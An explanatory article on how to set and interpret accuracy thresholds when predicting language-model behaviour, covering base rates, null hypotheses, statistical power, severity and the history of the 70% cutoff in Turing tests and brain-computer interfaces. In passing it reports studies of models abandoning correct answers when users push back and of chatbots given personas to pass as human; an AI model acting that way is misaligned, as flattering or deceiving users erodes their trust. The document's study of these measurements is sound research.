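# Accuracy thresholds for behavioural predictions in language-model evaluations

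## What an accuracy threshold is meant to show

A behavioural prediction is a forecast of what a language model will do on a given input. Researchers score these forecasts against what the model then does, for instance to learn whether a model can describe its own tendencies or whether someone's theory about it holds up on new cases. They often set an accuracy threshold, frequently a round figure such as 70%, and count any score at or above it as a success.

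Suppose a researcher claims to know a model well enough to predict its choices. She writes 50 scenarios in which a user makes a slightly unclear request, and the model either carries it out at once or asks a question first. She sets 70% accuracy as the threshold for success, writes one prediction per scenario, and runs the model once on each. Exactly 70% of her predictions (35 of 50) are correct, so she passes by her own rule.

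We can't yet tell how good a score of 35 is, because that depends largely on how often the model picks its more common option. Suppose it carries out the request at once in 32 of the 50 scenarios (64%). Someone who predicted "carries it out" for all 50 without reading them would score 32, only three fewer than the researcher. If the model had split evenly between the two options, the same strategy would have scored 25.

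What the score shows also depends on how well an uninformed observer would do, meaning someone who reads the scenarios and has a general idea of how AI assistants behave but has never studied this one. Such a person might guess that most assistants would check before deleting a folder but not before fixing a typo. If such guesses are also right 35 times, the score is no evidence that the researcher knows anything special about this model.

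### Four kinds of predictor

The researcher in the example works from a hypothesis about the model. Other predictors could sit the same test.

The predictions can come from the model itself. The researcher describes a scenario, asks the model which option it would take, runs the scenario separately and compares the two. In a version of this test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when a user pushes back, and asks the same model to predict those rates. It scores the predictions by correlation rather than by the number correct, but both methods test whether a model has information about its own behaviour.

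A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a simple linear probe predicts whether a model will call an outside tool, using only activations from before the model writes any reasoning. For the 50 scenarios, the researcher would train a probe on other, similar scenarios and use it to classify these as "acts" or "asks" before the model answers.

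A third predictor reads the model's explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this predictor in two phases. The predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage, and guesses how the model will answer the second question. It then guesses again after reading the model's explanation of its first answer. An explanation that captures what drove the first answer should improve the guess.

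*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) also uses the researcher's kind of prediction, which is made from a written hypothesis. Model diffing is the search for differences in behaviour between two models, and a hypothesis might be "model A adds more warnings than model B". Another language model judges pairs of responses that were not used to form the hypothesis. For each pair, it records whether the behaviour appears and, if so, whether the hypothesis is right about which model shows it.

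### The basic terms

Accuracy is the share of predictions that come true, here 35 out of 50, but evaluations differ in which cases they count. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* measures accuracy only on the response pairs in which the behaviour appears, and a separate figure, frequency, gives the share of pairs in which it appears. A hypothesis can therefore be fully accurate even if it rarely applies. The researcher, by contrast, must make a prediction for all 50 scenarios. If she could skip the hard ones, 70% would describe only the scenarios she chose to predict.

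The base rate is how often each possible behaviour occurs in the test set. Here the model acted at once in 64% of scenarios and asked in 36%. These figures depend on the model and the scenarios, so another 50 scenarios would probably give different ones. The researcher can estimate the base rate from earlier runs, but she has to run the test to learn the actual value.

A null hypothesis is most often the assumption that some effect has a size of zero (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). In behavioural prediction, it is the claim that the predictor lacks the specific knowledge or signal being tested, so there is more than one possible null. It could be that the predictor cannot tell one scenario from another and knows only that the model tends to act at once. It could also be that the predictor reads scenarios as well as anybody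 does but knows nothing particular to this model. A score can be good evidence against the first null and no evidence against the second.

The null distribution is the spread of scores that would arise if the null hypothesis were true. If the test were repeated many times, each time with new scenarios and a researcher who lacks the knowledge in question, the scores would vary by luck, and a few might reach 35.

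A baseline is the score of a simpler predictor on the same items. The 32 from the constant guess is one baseline, and the uninformed observer's score is another. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model will succeed at a task. It compares the probe with two predictors that don't use the activations, one based on the words of the prompt and the other on only the number of words. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends baselines because without one an evaluator cannot tell whether 10% is a strong performance or a poor one.

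The false pass rate is the probability of reaching the threshold when the null hypothesis is true. In the example, it is the chance that a researcher without the claimed knowledge gets 35 or more right. It depends on the number of scenarios, the base rate and the choice of null as well as the 70% threshold, and can be calculated once these are set.

Power is the probability of reaching the threshold when a real effect of a stated size exists. Suppose the researcher does understand the model and would be right 75% of the time over thousands of such scenarios. On one set of 50, she could still get only 33 right and miss the threshold. A larger test would make that less likely, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to choose the number of items with a power analysis. With a fixed pass mark, however, a researcher whose long-run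 accuracy is 68% becomes more likely to fail as the test gets longer, even though she predicts better than the constant guess.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same scenario can end differently on two runs. If a model asks a question in six runs out of ten, even a perfect predictor can't be sure what it will do on the next run. The noise ceiling is the best score such a predictor could reach. If the ceiling is 72%, the researcher's 70% is close to the best possible score, and a pass mark of 80% is impossible to reach. Blandfort and Pawar estimate a ceiling for every model on every evaluation and drop the cases where behaviour is too noisy, or too nearly constant, to predict. They point out that without a ceiling, a low score could mean either that the predictor has no signal or that there is nothing measurable to predict.

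A positive control checks that a test can detect an effect by running it on a case where the effect is known to be present. The researcher could instruct the model to ask first whenever a request mentions money and to act at once otherwise, confirm on other examples that the model obeys, and then predict its choices from the rule. If her accuracy is still below 70%, something is wrong with the test, perhaps a script that misreads the model's replies, and a failure in the original experiment would be weak evidence against her hypothesis. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the general point for probes. A failed search does not show that the model lacks the information, because the result covers only one instrument on one set of cases, and its weight depends on the instrument's sensitivity and the study's power.

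Preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses, analyses and decision rules, made before anyone sees the outcome data. The researcher would file her 50 scenarios, her predictions and the 70% mark, together with a rule for replies that fit neither option. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for more in AI evaluations, including review and approval of the experiments and of draft reports before work on the model starts. In practice, the procedure is sometimes less strict. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use. The researchers froze their predictions before they inspected the held-out measurements, but they disclose that the predictions incorporate a change made to their method after the model's release. Preregistration stops a researcher from changing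 the mark once she has seen the score, but it doesn't ensure that the mark is sensible. She could register 70% in good faith without knowing that always guessing the same option would score 64%.

### Three questions behind one pass mark

Researchers often use a single accuracy threshold to judge whether predictions carry any signal, whether it is the kind of signal they claim, and whether it is strong enough to act on. Each of these questions needs its own reference point, and 70% may be higher than necessary for one and far too low for another.

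Neuroscientists had to separate these questions when they began training classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person was looking at. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, describe the simplest case, in which a person sees either a blue circle or a red square and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy above that rate is evidence that the recordings contain some information about the picture. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, add that accuracy only has to be reliably better than chance for this purpose. A test for any signal therefore compares accuracy with the null distribution, which is the range of scores expected from a predictor with no information about the individual items. For someone who always names the option the model chooses more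 often, that distribution centres on about 64% rather than 50%. Because scores vary less in larger samples, 67% over several thousand scenarios could be convincing evidence of a signal even though 70% over 50 scenarios is not.

It is harder to show that the signal is of the claimed kind, because a predictor can beat chance for reasons unrelated to the claim. This requires a baseline that has everything except the knowledge at issue. For a model that forecasts its own behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar use the same question asked about "capable AI agents in general". A probe should be compared with a predictor that sees only the text of the prompt, since a probe that picks out scenarios about deleting files may have detected only what a reader would notice in the prompt. For a reader of explanations, the natural baseline is the same reader without the explanation, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*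 (2026) uses. Researchers who forecast a new model's behaviour can compare their forecast with a naive one that assumes no change from the previous model, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does.

The researcher in the example might beat the uninformed observer merely because she knows that this model tends to act immediately. That is one fact about this particular model's habits, whereas she may have claimed to understand its choices case by case. Sion makes a similar distinction about a model's internals. A probe may show that activations contain information about a possible future, but this does not establish that the model worked that future out or that the information influenced what it did.

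Whether a signal is strong enough to act on depends on what someone plans to do with it. A developer might want to drop human review for every request where the researcher predicts that the model will ask first. The developer would need to compare the consequences of mistakes with those of the method already in use. Accuracy doesn't fully capture these consequences, because it counts all 15 of the researcher's wrong predictions alike. A needless review wastes a little time, but a request that the model carries out unreviewed, after the researcher predicted it would ask first, could do real damage.

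Statistical significance does not answer the developer's question either. Greenland and colleagues list the belief that a significant result must be important among the common misreadings of statistical tests, since even a very small effect can reach significance in a large study. In brain research, Grootswagers and colleagues contrast the study of brain function with work on brain-computer interfaces, which people operate through their brain signals and where the goal is the highest possible accuracy. The classifiers in *Inferring Arm Movement Direction from EEG Signals Using Explainable Deep Learning* do better than guessing, which is evidence that scalp recordings carry information about the direction of a movement, but they are not accurate enough for a practical device.

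Conversely, a prediction can be useful without being of the claimed kind. Hebart and Baker describe a 2006 competition to predict, from brain scans, how viewers rated segments of a film. The winners were data scientists who said they knew little about the brain. Many of the locations their classifier relied on were in the brain's fluid-filled cavities and other regions that researchers associate with noise, so it may have been picking up head movements. That is a failure as neuroscience, but Hebart and Baker see no objection to using such a source for pure prediction, provided it is present wherever the predictor will be used. Likewise, the developer could rely on the uninformed observer's guesses if they were accurate enough, whether or not the researcher knows anything special about the model.

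## The statistics of a pass mark

The researcher who predicted 35 of 50 choices correctly can calculate how often someone without her claimed knowledge would reach her 70% mark. She needs the number of scenarios and that person's expected accuracy over a very long test. The same calculation, using the accuracy she would have if her claim were true, gives her own chance of passing.

### The false pass rate

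Suppose a predictor has the same probability p of being right on every item, and that its success on one item has no bearing on the next. The number of correct predictions among n items then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The probability of getting k or more right is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for every j from k to n.

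X is the number of correct predictions, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n predictions are correct. When p is the accuracy under the null hypothesis and k is the pass mark, the sum is the false pass rate.

If a predictor flips a coin for each of ten items, there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Seven answers are right in 120 of them, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in one. That makes 176 patterns, so a coin-flipper scores 70% or better with probability 0.17.

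The table gives exact values for the coin-flipper and for someone who always names the model's more common option and is right 64% of the time. The last two columns show the lowest pass mark that keeps the false pass rate at or below 5%.

| Items | Score for 70% | False pass rate, 50% null | False pass rate, 64% null | 5% mark, 50% null | 5% mark, 64% null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.172 | 0.487 | 9 (90%) | 10 (100%) |
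| 20 | 14 | 0.058 | 0.380 | 15 (75%) | 17 (85%) |
| 50 | 35 | 0.003 | 0.233 | 32 (64%) | 38 (76%) |
| 100 | 70 | 0.00004 | 0.125 | 59 (59%) | 73 (73%) |
| 200 | 140 | below 0.00001 | 0.044 | 113 (56.5%) | 140 (70%) |

A score of 35 out of 50 is strong evidence against coin-flipping, and the researcher could have set her pass mark as low as 32. But always guessing the same answer would score at least 35 on nearly one in four such tests, so the result is only weak evidence against that strategy. She would have needed a pass mark of 38 to keep that rate to 5%.

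The false pass rate of a 70% mark therefore depends on the null. On 200 items, flipping a coin reaches the mark less than once in a hundred million tests. If the model picks one option 80% of the time, always guessing that option reaches it in more than 999 tests out of 1,000. Someone who sets the mark before measuring the null can't know which case applies.

A base rate measured on a small sample can be very uncertain. The model acted at once in 32 of the 50 scenarios, which is compatible with a long-run rate from about 49% to 77%. Over that range, the false pass rate of the 70% mark goes from about 0.002 to 0.9. The researcher would do better to estimate the base rate from several hundred earlier runs, or to use a permutation test, which builds the null distribution by shuffling labels.

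The 5% mark can also be far below any score that sounds like success. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) uses the binomial formula to test an AI agent that identifies how a small molecule fits into a protein. Random choice succeeds only about 7.7% of the time, so three correct answers out of ten would be enough to pass. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a language test with three possible answers and 114 items, uses the same method to set its smallest passing score at 47, or 41.2%, because the probability of scoring 46 or more by chance is 0.07.

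### Repeated items and repeated attempts

The formula assumes that items are independent, and in many evaluations they aren't. Suppose the researcher had written ten situations and made five lightly reworded versions of each. If the model behaves the same way in all five versions of a situation, and she makes the same prediction for all five, her 50 scenarios contain only ten separate tests. A coin-flipper's chance of reaching 70% then rises from 0.003 to 0.17, the same as for ten items.

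*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case, a project to build a classifier that sorts messages in Kinyarwanda by how urgently the patient needs care. Its evaluation set had 17,942 rows, but a program had generated all of them from nine sentences. Bayizere counts distinct sentences instead of rows and concludes that the set supports no verdict.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, calculates that with 100 independent items and a true accuracy of 75%, a score will usually fall within 7 points of that figure. He calls this a best case. In real brain-imaging data, where observations from the same person or session resemble each other, the margin was at least 10 points in each direction.

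Repeated attempts raise the false pass rate too. Suppose a researcher tests five unrelated hypotheses, each on its own set of 50 scenarios, and reports the best result. If none of the hypotheses is better than the constant guess, the probability that at least one reaches 35 is 0.73. Raising the mark to 38 reduces this to 0.22, still more than four times the nominal 5%.

Varoquaux showed the same thing with real data. He relabelled a brain-scan dataset so that no classifier should have beaten 50%, then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 scanning sessions, the scores stayed between 44% and 52%. With only four sessions, some variants reached 71%. An analyst free to choose among them could have passed a 70% threshold even though the data contained no signal.

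### Power

A predictor whose true, or long-run, accuracy is above the pass mark can also fail by chance. The next table gives the probability of scoring 70% or better at three levels of true accuracy.

| Items | True accuracy 70% | True accuracy 75% | True accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.776 | 0.879 |
| 20 | 0.608 | 0.786 | 0.913 |
| 50 | 0.569 | 0.837 | 0.969 |
| 100 | 0.549 | 0.896 | 0.994 |
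| 200 | 0.535 | 0.955 | above 0.999 |

A predictor whose true accuracy is exactly 70% passes a little more than half the time, however long the test is. Its scores fall above the pass mark about as often as below it. The excess over one half comes mostly from scores of exactly 70%, which count as passes.

A predictor with a true accuracy of 75% is likely to pass a 50-item test, but only because the mark is lenient. If the researcher raises the mark to 38 to guard against the constant guess, the same predictor passes 51% of the time. With 100 items and a mark of 73, it passes 72% of the time. With 200 items and a mark of 140, it passes 95% of the time, and the false pass rate is still below 5%. Adding items is the only way to reduce both false passes and false failures at once.

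A failure is hard to interpret when the test has low power. The psychologist Paul Meehl objected that researchers in his field routinely counted non-significant results against a theory without asking whether the study could have detected the effect. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he compares relying on a study with 60% power to testing for acids with a jar of papers, knowing that 40% of them will give the wrong answer. Nobody would conclude from one of those papers that a substance is not an acid. By the same standard, a score of 37 against a pass mark of 38 is weak evidence against the researcher's claim.

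### Why a third verdict is necessary

The researcher could judge the range of accuracies compatible with her score instead of the score alone. A 95% confidence interval gives such a range, calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in at least 95% of tests. For a score of 35 out of 50, the exact binomial interval runs from about 55% to 82%.

Under a rule based on the interval, a predictor passes if the whole interval is above 70% and fails if the whole interval is below it. With 50 items, a pass requires at least 42 correct, and 27 or fewer is a failure. A score from 28 to 41 is undecided. Counting it as a failure would treat a lack of evidence as evidence that the accuracy is low.

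The rule protects well against false passes but requires much longer tests. Even a predictor with a true accuracy of 80% gets 42 or more out of 50 only 31% of the time. Bayizere calculated how many test items a medical classifier would need for the lower end of the interval to clear the mark with at least 80% power. A classifier with a true accuracy of 86% would need 710 items to clear a mark of 82%. For detecting critical cases, where the mark was 91%, it would need 365 items if it truly catches 95% of those cases, but 1,535 if it catches 93%.

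Some rules require stronger evidence for a pass than for a failure. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which evaluates a model that chooses among listed options, requires the whole interval to be on the safe side for a pass, but records a failure if the score itself is on the wrong side. On the researcher's test, a score of 42 or more would still pass, a score below 35 would fail, and a score from 35 to 41 would be inconclusive. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a pass. A predictor exactly at the mark would fail a little under half the time and almost never pass.

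In *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) add a verdict for differences too small to matter. In their example, a company tests a sales tactic and decides beforehand that any change of less than $10,000 a month in either direction is practically zero. It will ban the tactic if the whole 95% interval lies below −$10,000, require it if that interval lies above $10,000, and leave the choice to its branches if the whole 90% interval lies between the two. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as it currently is for the leading model on *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of clinical knowledge with a similar rule.

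The company in the example then keeps collecting data until it reaches a conclusion. This is risky with ordinary intervals, because each new look at the data is another chance to reach a conclusion by luck. Researchers who expect to extend a test should fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter interval at each one.

### When a pass supports a claim

These calculations rest on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that a theory earns support only by surviving tests that it was in real danger of failing. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, illustrates this with a theory of the weather. If the theory correctly predicts that it will rain sometime in April, that is little support, because rain in April was likely anyway. Correctly predicting which seven days in April will have rain gives people reason to take the theory seriously, because a false theory would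 be very unlikely to get them all right.

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) turns the idea into a requirement for statistical tests. Data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and there is a high probability that they would have agreed with it less well if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. For a predictor that scores exactly at its pass mark, the severity is one minus the false pass rate.

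How severe a test the researcher's 35 out of 50 provides therefore depends on what she claims. If she claims to do better than a coin, she would have fallen short with probability 0.997 had the claim been false. That probability drops to 0.77 if she claims to know more than the base rate, and to 0.43 if she claims to understand this model better than an uninformed observer whose long-run accuracy is also 70%. In the last case, she was more likely than not to pass even without any special knowledge.

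When two predictors answer the same items, a paired comparison usually has more statistical power than an unpaired one. *Rigel-Ladon* uses the exact McNemar test, which ignores the items where both predictors are right or both are wrong. Suppose the researcher and the observer disagree on ten scenarios and the researcher is right in nine of them. If neither were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and she would be right in at least nine with probability 0.011. Even a test of 50 items could therefore give convincing evidence that she is the better predictor.

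Many Bayesian statisticians reject the severity requirement. They compare how probable the observed score is under two rival hypotheses and disregard scores that might have occurred but didn't. In the researcher's case, the result still depends on the choice of null hypothesis. A score of 35 is about 61 times as probable if her accuracy is 70% as if it is 50%, but only 1.5 times as probable as if it is 64%, the accuracy of a constant guess. The factor of 61 is therefore not evidence that she predicts better than a constant guess. Mayo warns that the better supported of two hypotheses can still be poorly tested, because a third might explain the data equally well.

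The two schools disagree about a researcher who tries several hypotheses and reports the best. Mayo holds that the search weakens the evidence, because it makes a good score likely even when every hypothesis is false. On the rival view, the evidence in a given score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which the number of attempts doesn't change. A Bayesian can still be sceptical of a hypothesis picked after the fact by giving it a low prior probability. But Mayo's position is hard to avoid for a pass mark, since the mark is meant to control how often unfounded claims pass.

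### Beating exact chance

A test with a nominal false pass rate of 5% can still be easy to pass, because its null hypothesis is almost certainly false. Meehl made this argument about observational studies of differences between people. In such data, he wrote in 1990, "everything correlates to some extent with everything else", a fact he called the crud factor.

His main illustration came from a questionnaire given to 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. He and David Lykken compared 15 variables, including birth order, religion, leisure activities and attitude to school. All 105 pairings were statistically significant. The differences were real, and some had no obvious explanation.

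Meehl then calculated how often this would let a worthless theory succeed. He imagined psychologists who draw a theory from one pot and two variables from another, then predict the direction of the correlation at random. He assumed that variables in the field correlate at 0.30 on average and that a typical study compares two groups of 37 people. Such a study would detect the correlation about 64% of the time, and half of those results would be in the predicted direction. The worthless theory would therefore succeed in about one study in three, rather than the 5% expected from the significance level. The figure depends on the assumed 0.30, and Meehl admitted that nobody knew accurately how large the crud factor was in a given field.

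With enough test items, a behavioural prediction can pass a significance test even if it is barely more accurate than chance. Longer requests may lead a model to ask more questions, and requests about money may lead it to hesitate, so any predictor that picks up on wording will do slightly better than chance. A predictor with a true accuracy of 52%, tested against a 50% null at the 5% level, passes about 6% of the time with 50 items and more than 99% of the time with 10,000, though its accuracy is no more useful with the larger test.

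*CamSpokenNLI* tests whether a system can tell how a second sentence relates to a first, in Cameroon Pidgin English or Camfranglais, a mixed urban language. In six runs, the system saw only the second sentence, so it could not work out the relation, but it still beat the one-third chance rate in five of them. In one of these runs it got 60 of 114 items right, more than in any run with both Camfranglais sentences. Beating chance on this test is therefore poor evidence that a system compares the sentences. A fairer null is the score a system gets from the second sentence alone.

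### The smallest effect worth detecting

One remedy is to test against the smallest difference that would matter. Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, calls this the smallest effect size of interest. In a minimum-effect test, the null hypothesis includes every difference from zero up to this size, so a pass shows that the effect is larger.

The smallest effect that matters can come from a theory. Lakens describes a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. The researchers measured an increase in redness, but it was too small to see with the naked eye, which counted against the hypothesis even though the difference was real. The smallest effect that matters can also come from costs. If people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation, a treatment that costs $20 a year has to prevent at least half a day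 of irritation annually to be worth its price.

The developer from the previous section could do a similar calculation. Suppose each wrong prediction costs $2 on average, and each of the researcher's predictions costs 10 cents more than a constant guess. Her predictions are worth buying only if they are right at least 5 percentage points more often than the constant guess, because 5% of $2 is 10 cents. The null accuracy then rises from 64% to 69%. To keep the false pass rate at 5% or less, the pass mark has to be 41 (82%) on a 50-question test or 150 (75%) on a 200-question test. Someone whose true accuracy is 75% would reach 150 only about half the time, so the developer would need a considerably longer test to confirm a modest advantage.

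The same reasoning applies to claims that two things perform equally well. A non-significant difference doesn't show that they do, since a small test may miss a large difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Under rules fixed in advance, it sets a margin of 2 percentage points and calculates how many items a test needs to rule out a larger difference. It labels any claim based on fewer items "underpowered for its own assertion", whether or not the claim is true.

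### Deriving the cutoff from the costs of error

The false pass rate, which statisticians call alpha, is set at 5% by convention. *Justify Your Alpha* calls 5% suboptimal as a default and recommends considering the rate of misses when choosing alpha. One method minimises the combined rate of false passes and misses, and another makes the two rates equal. *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025) provides software for both.

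Suppose the researcher has 50 scenarios and wants to distinguish a true accuracy of 75% from the constant guess's 64%. Each possible pass mark gives a different pair of error rates.

| Mark out of 50 | False pass rate (true accuracy 64%) | Miss rate (true accuracy 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.334 | 0.098 |
| 35 | 0.233 | 0.163 |
| 36 | 0.151 | 0.252 |
| 37 | 0.090 | 0.363 |
| 38 | 0.049 | 0.489 |
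| 39 | 0.025 | 0.618 |

If the two errors are equally bad and the two accuracies were equally plausible beforehand, the best mark is the one with the lowest combined error rate, which is 35, the researcher's 70%. If a false pass is four times as bad as a miss, the best mark is 38, the same as under the 5% convention. Her mark was therefore reasonable for someone who considers both errors equally bad, but she would have needed to know the null to justify it.

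A fixed alpha of 5% can also mislead in very large tests. With 1,000 scenarios and a 64% null, 666 correct predictions (66.6%) are enough to reach significance. Yet that score is about ten million times more likely if the true accuracy is 64% than if it is 75%. *Justify Your Alpha* gives this problem, known as Lindley's paradox, as its second reason for abandoning the 5% default. The software by Lakens and Maier can lower alpha as the sample grows.

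Cutoffs that come from an error target can differ widely between settings that look alike. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that act on a model's answer only when the model assigns it a high enough probability, and otherwise pass the request to a person. On one set of requests, the cutoff needed to keep errors among the automatic answers within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 depending on the language. With a uniform cutoff of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests automatically but only 27% of Javanese ones. A fixed pass mark for a predictor's accuracy has the same defect as a uniform cutoff for a model's confidence, because the same number has different consequences in different settings.

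### Is every cutoff arbitrary?

A defender of the 70% mark could argue, with some truth, that all cutoffs are arbitrary, including p below 0.05, and that anchoring a threshold only moves the arbitrary choice somewhere else. Lakens describes a popular way of setting the smallest effect of interest, which is to use the effect that an earlier study had 33% power to detect, but concedes that 30% or 35% would have done as well. Applying severity requires a similar choice, because "with high probability" has to be given a number. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that if this number stays fixed as the sample grows, judgements of severity do not converge on the right answer.

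Although both are conventions, a 5% false pass rate is more informative than a 70% accuracy mark. In any test where the null is accurate, a 5% rate means that at most one in twenty predictors without the claimed knowledge will pass. A 70% mark can let through almost none of them or almost all, depending on the test. A reader who finds 5% too lenient can also recalculate the mark. At 1%, the researcher's mark would be 41 instead of 38. If only the 70% mark is given, a reader can't make this correction until someone measures the null.

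Setting an anchored threshold still requires deciding which scenarios represent the behaviour, how large a margin above the null would matter, and how to weigh false passes against misses. The choice of null affects the threshold at least as much as the choice of error rate. Replacing the coin-flipper with the constant guess raises the 5% mark on 50 items from 32 to 38. Replacing the constant guess with an uninformed observer who is right 70% of the time raises it by another three items, to 41, as much as tightening the false pass rate from 5% to 1% would.

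## Where 70% and other conventional cutoffs come from

Researchers in several fields were using 70% (or 0.70) as a cutoff long before anyone tested a language model. Of the best-known examples, one began as a forecast, another as a practical requirement for typing, and a third as advice on saving time in early research. None came from calculating false pass rates or the harm errors would cause.

### Turing's forecast

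In Alan Turing's imitation game, now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He gave no reason for the figure but offered it as one of his beliefs about the future, adding that conjectures do no harm if readers can tell them apart from proved facts.

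Later researchers turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time mistakes the machine for the person the other 30% of the time, and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) treats this 30% as Turing's criterion. GPT-4 met it with some prompts, but with none did it meet the stricter criterion that interrogators judge the machine human as often as they judge real people human. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, outperformed GPT-3.5 and several of the GPT-4 prompts.

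In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual people 67%. The two criteria again gave different results, since GPT-4 was far above Turing's 30% but below the human rate.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to Turing's original arrangement, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time. After up to five minutes, the interrogator chose which of the two was human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They analysed 1,023 games.

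| System | Chosen as the human | Interrogators correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to adopt a persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 passes by Turing's figure, since interrogators were right less than 70% of the time. But the result depends on the interrogators. Student interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 without the persona in 72% of games, so it would have failed with them.

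Jones and Bergen instead counted a system as passing if interrogators did not choose it as the human significantly less than 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Inattentive interrogators could produce that result with any machine, because they would be guessing. ELIZA served as a positive control for this, since attentive people should be able to tell that it is a machine. Interrogators in both groups identified it at rates well above chance.

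A control does not solve the problem of small samples. Prolific participants chose GPT-4.5 without the persona in 32 of 76 games (42%), which was not significantly below 50%, but the same rate over 200 games would have been. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is stronger because interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more than half the time, so its pass does not depend on failing to find a difference.

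ELIZA's score also shows how lenient Turing's 30% figure is. ELIZA won 20 of 73 games with Prolific participants, and two more wins would have taken it past 30%. If its true win rate with such participants is the observed 27%, it would reach 30% in about a third of repeat studies of that size. Without its score, readers wouldn't know that a simple program from the 1960s comes so close.

### Usable brain-computer interfaces

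In research on brain-computer interfaces, a 70% criterion separates people who can use a device from those who can't. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface for Tetraplegics* credits the criterion to *A binary spelling interface with random errors* (Perelmouter and Birbaumer, 2000), which describes a speller for people who can't type. The user selects each letter through a series of two-way choices. The system may misread any of them, so the design includes a delete function.

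Accuracy strongly affects the speed of such a speller. Suppose each letter takes five two-way choices, enough for 32 characters, and undoing a mistake takes one extra correct choice. If p is the accuracy of a single choice, the user advances by 2p − 1 steps per choice on average. A letter then takes about 6 choices at 90% accuracy, 12.5 at 70% and 25 at 60%, while at 50% the user makes no progress on average.

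*How standardized are “standard protocols”?* reviews training in which people learn to control slow changes in their brain signals. Patients typically had to reach a stable success rate of 70–75% before they moved on to spelling, so the criterion had a clear practical purpose. However, spelling slows gradually as accuracy falls, with no abrupt change at 70%. Whether 25 choices per letter is too many depends on how long each choice takes and what else the person can use to communicate.

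Later studies applied the figure to other devices. *The ASME-speller* describes a system that lets users choose among 30 options by listening to sounds, and it uses 70% as the accuracy needed for effective communication. Random choice would be right 3.3% of the time with 30 options, compared with 50% with two. The usual formula for information transfer assumes that errors fall evenly across the wrong options. By that formula, a 70% accurate choice conveys about 0.12 bits with two options and 2.6 bits with 30, which is more than twenty times as much.

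Seven of the ten participants in the 30-option study scored above 0.70, but only three of them had a 95% confidence interval entirely above it. Nine participants exceeded the study's limit for chance performance, 0.13. This shows that nearly everyone had some control over the device, though the evidence that they had enough for effective communication was much weaker.

The justification for 70% sometimes weakened as researchers cited one another. McCane and colleagues (2014) called 70% accuracy necessary for acceptable communication, citing Sellers and colleagues (2006), who had said only that communication might take unacceptably long if accuracy was below 60%.

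The choice of threshold matters a lot when many people score between 60% and 70%. Researchers often call people below the threshold "BCI illiterate". Allison and Neuper (2010) discuss a study that used a 60% threshold and found 6.7% of participants below it. At 70%, 48.7% would have received that label.

*EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms* tested 54 people on three types of brain-computer interface. The accuracy cutoff was 70% for the type that relies on imagined movement and 90% for the two that rely on the brain's responses to visual stimuli. In the first session, 56% of people fell below the cutoff for imagined movement, compared with 11% and 13% for the other two, despite the higher cutoff. Everyone met the cutoff for at least one type.

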